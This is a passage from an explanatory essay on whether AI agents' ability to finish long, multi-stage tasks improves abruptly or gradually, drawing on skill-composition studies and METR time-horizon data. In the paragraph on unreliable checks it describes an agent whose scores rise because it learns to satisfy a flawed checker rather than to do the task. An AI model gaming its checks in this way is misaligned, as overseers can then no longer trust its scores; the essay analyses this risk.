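Two other results count against the idea that lack of practice explains the whole gap. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on the number puzzle Countdown. Every pattern of arithmetic was about equally common in training, but some remained less reliable. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model divided one pair of numbers by another, 88% of its answers were correct. When it divided a single number by an expression containing three others, 61% were correct, because it had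 to commit to the division before working out the harder part. Saving a file for a later stage requires similar foresight, so it might stay difficult even with plenty of practice.

The other result comes from questions that require several facts from a set of passages. Shin and colleagues' smallest model answered only about half of the two-fact questions correctly even when it received the parts one at a time. Training on combinations raised its accuracy without that help from 22.4% to 33.8%. In such cases, weak components limit integration, and no amount of practice at connecting them would produce an abrupt improvement.

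### Why agents may improve more gradually

The synthetic tasks have a few kinds of parts, instant checks and an unlimited supply of problems. Agents' tasks have many kinds of connections between stages, and practice with some may not carry over fully to others. In the command test, accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in the training combinations and 46% when none had, although the model had practiced each command on its own. If agents learn in a similar way, each kind of connection could improve quickly but at a different time, and average performance over many tasks would rise smoothly.

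Current agents are also often past the plateau. A model that already completes a fifth or half of its training tasks has plenty of successes to learn from, so it has no hidden ability that training could suddenly release. Training on connections hasn't always brought large gains either. After such training, *CrossEnv*'s agent completed only 8.3% of the cases that tested joint success across services.

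On tasks where agents do start near zero, feedback is slow. At a success rate of 0.1% and four hours per attempt, one success takes an average of 4,000 hours of agent time. Qwen 3.8 gained six points over 48 updates using 24,600 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, that many attempts would produce about 25 successes. Shorter tasks and warm starts can reduce this time, but someone has to build them. AceGRPO had 134 competitions to train on, while a program can generate unlimited string problems.

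Unreliable checks distort rewards most on the plateau, when successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 1% of failures. If the true success rate is 10%, about 8% of rewarded attempts are failures, but if it is 0.1%, about 91% are. The score could then rise abruptly because the agent has learned to satisfy the checker, without any improvement in integration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

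Developers already train on software tasks that take hours, so they have probably made some of the easiest gains there. More gains may remain in machine-learning research, where most reported training used single steps or cut projects short.

### Whether the time-horizon trend shows jumps

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how models handle longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that exponential growth fits the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. According to Newsroom America, the horizon doubled about every four months.

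Success on a particular task can still rise quickly when the trend is exponential and has no jump in it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with one in which success falls exponentially with task length, and finds that the two give similar results on a set of programming puzzles. In the second curve, success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the horizon, the task length at which success is 50%. For an eight-hour task, success would be 6% with a two-hour horizon, 25% with four hours, 50% with eight and 71% with sixteen. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would go from two hours to sixteen in a year, and a user who tried such a task at the beginning and end of that year would see a large change.

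In two earlier cases where developers began training a new ability directly, progress seems to have sped up rather than jumped. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that tasks with answers that are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had considered it possible that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. It didn't reach eight hours, but its doubling time fell from a historical figure of about 210 days to about 135, without any very large jumps.

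The clearest candidate for a jump came in early 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Doubling every four months would have given about 7.7 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result fits both the trend and a very large jump. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used then, because the suite has too few long tasks.

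Reanalyses support the trend in time horizons more than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a jump across the first range is little evidence of greater ability.

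METR extended its tests in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. The report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

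Progress in real work may be slower than on these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work. That would put OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. The ratio is rough because the 26.7 hours comes from converting another capability index into time horizons. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to treat a jump on a benchmark as a jump for users.

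The trend also doesn't measure integration separately. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a system in which each fix reveals new problems, and it doesn't count a thousand separate problems as one long task. Success on such tasks depends on integration, but longer tasks may also contain harder steps. A jump in the trend could come from a larger model that is better at each step, and a smooth trend could hide a sudden improvement in one kind of connection between steps.

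### Observations that would separate the two views

A better test would measure stages and whole tasks together, as Peng and colleagues do when they compare an agent's actual success with the success predicted from its stage results.

| Kind of change | Evidence for an abrupt gain | Evidence for gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Within a training run | Whole-task success rises steeply while success on separate stages barely changes | Both rise together, or different connections improve at different times |
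| Between model generations | Most of the gap between predicted and actual success closes in one release | The gap shrinks by a similar amount with each release |
| In use | The share of delegated projects that pass independent checks leaps on an unchanged mix of work | The share follows the curve that a steadily growing horizon predicts |

Suppose an agent's results on individual stages predict 60% success on the whole task, but it achieves 20%. If a version trained on whole tasks achieved 55% while the prediction stayed at 60%, that would be strong evidence of a sudden gain in integration. If the prediction instead rose to 90% and success to 55%, better performance on individual stages could account for much of the improvement. Both versions would need the same harness and computing budget, and the checker would have to detect errors such as evaluation on the wrong rows.
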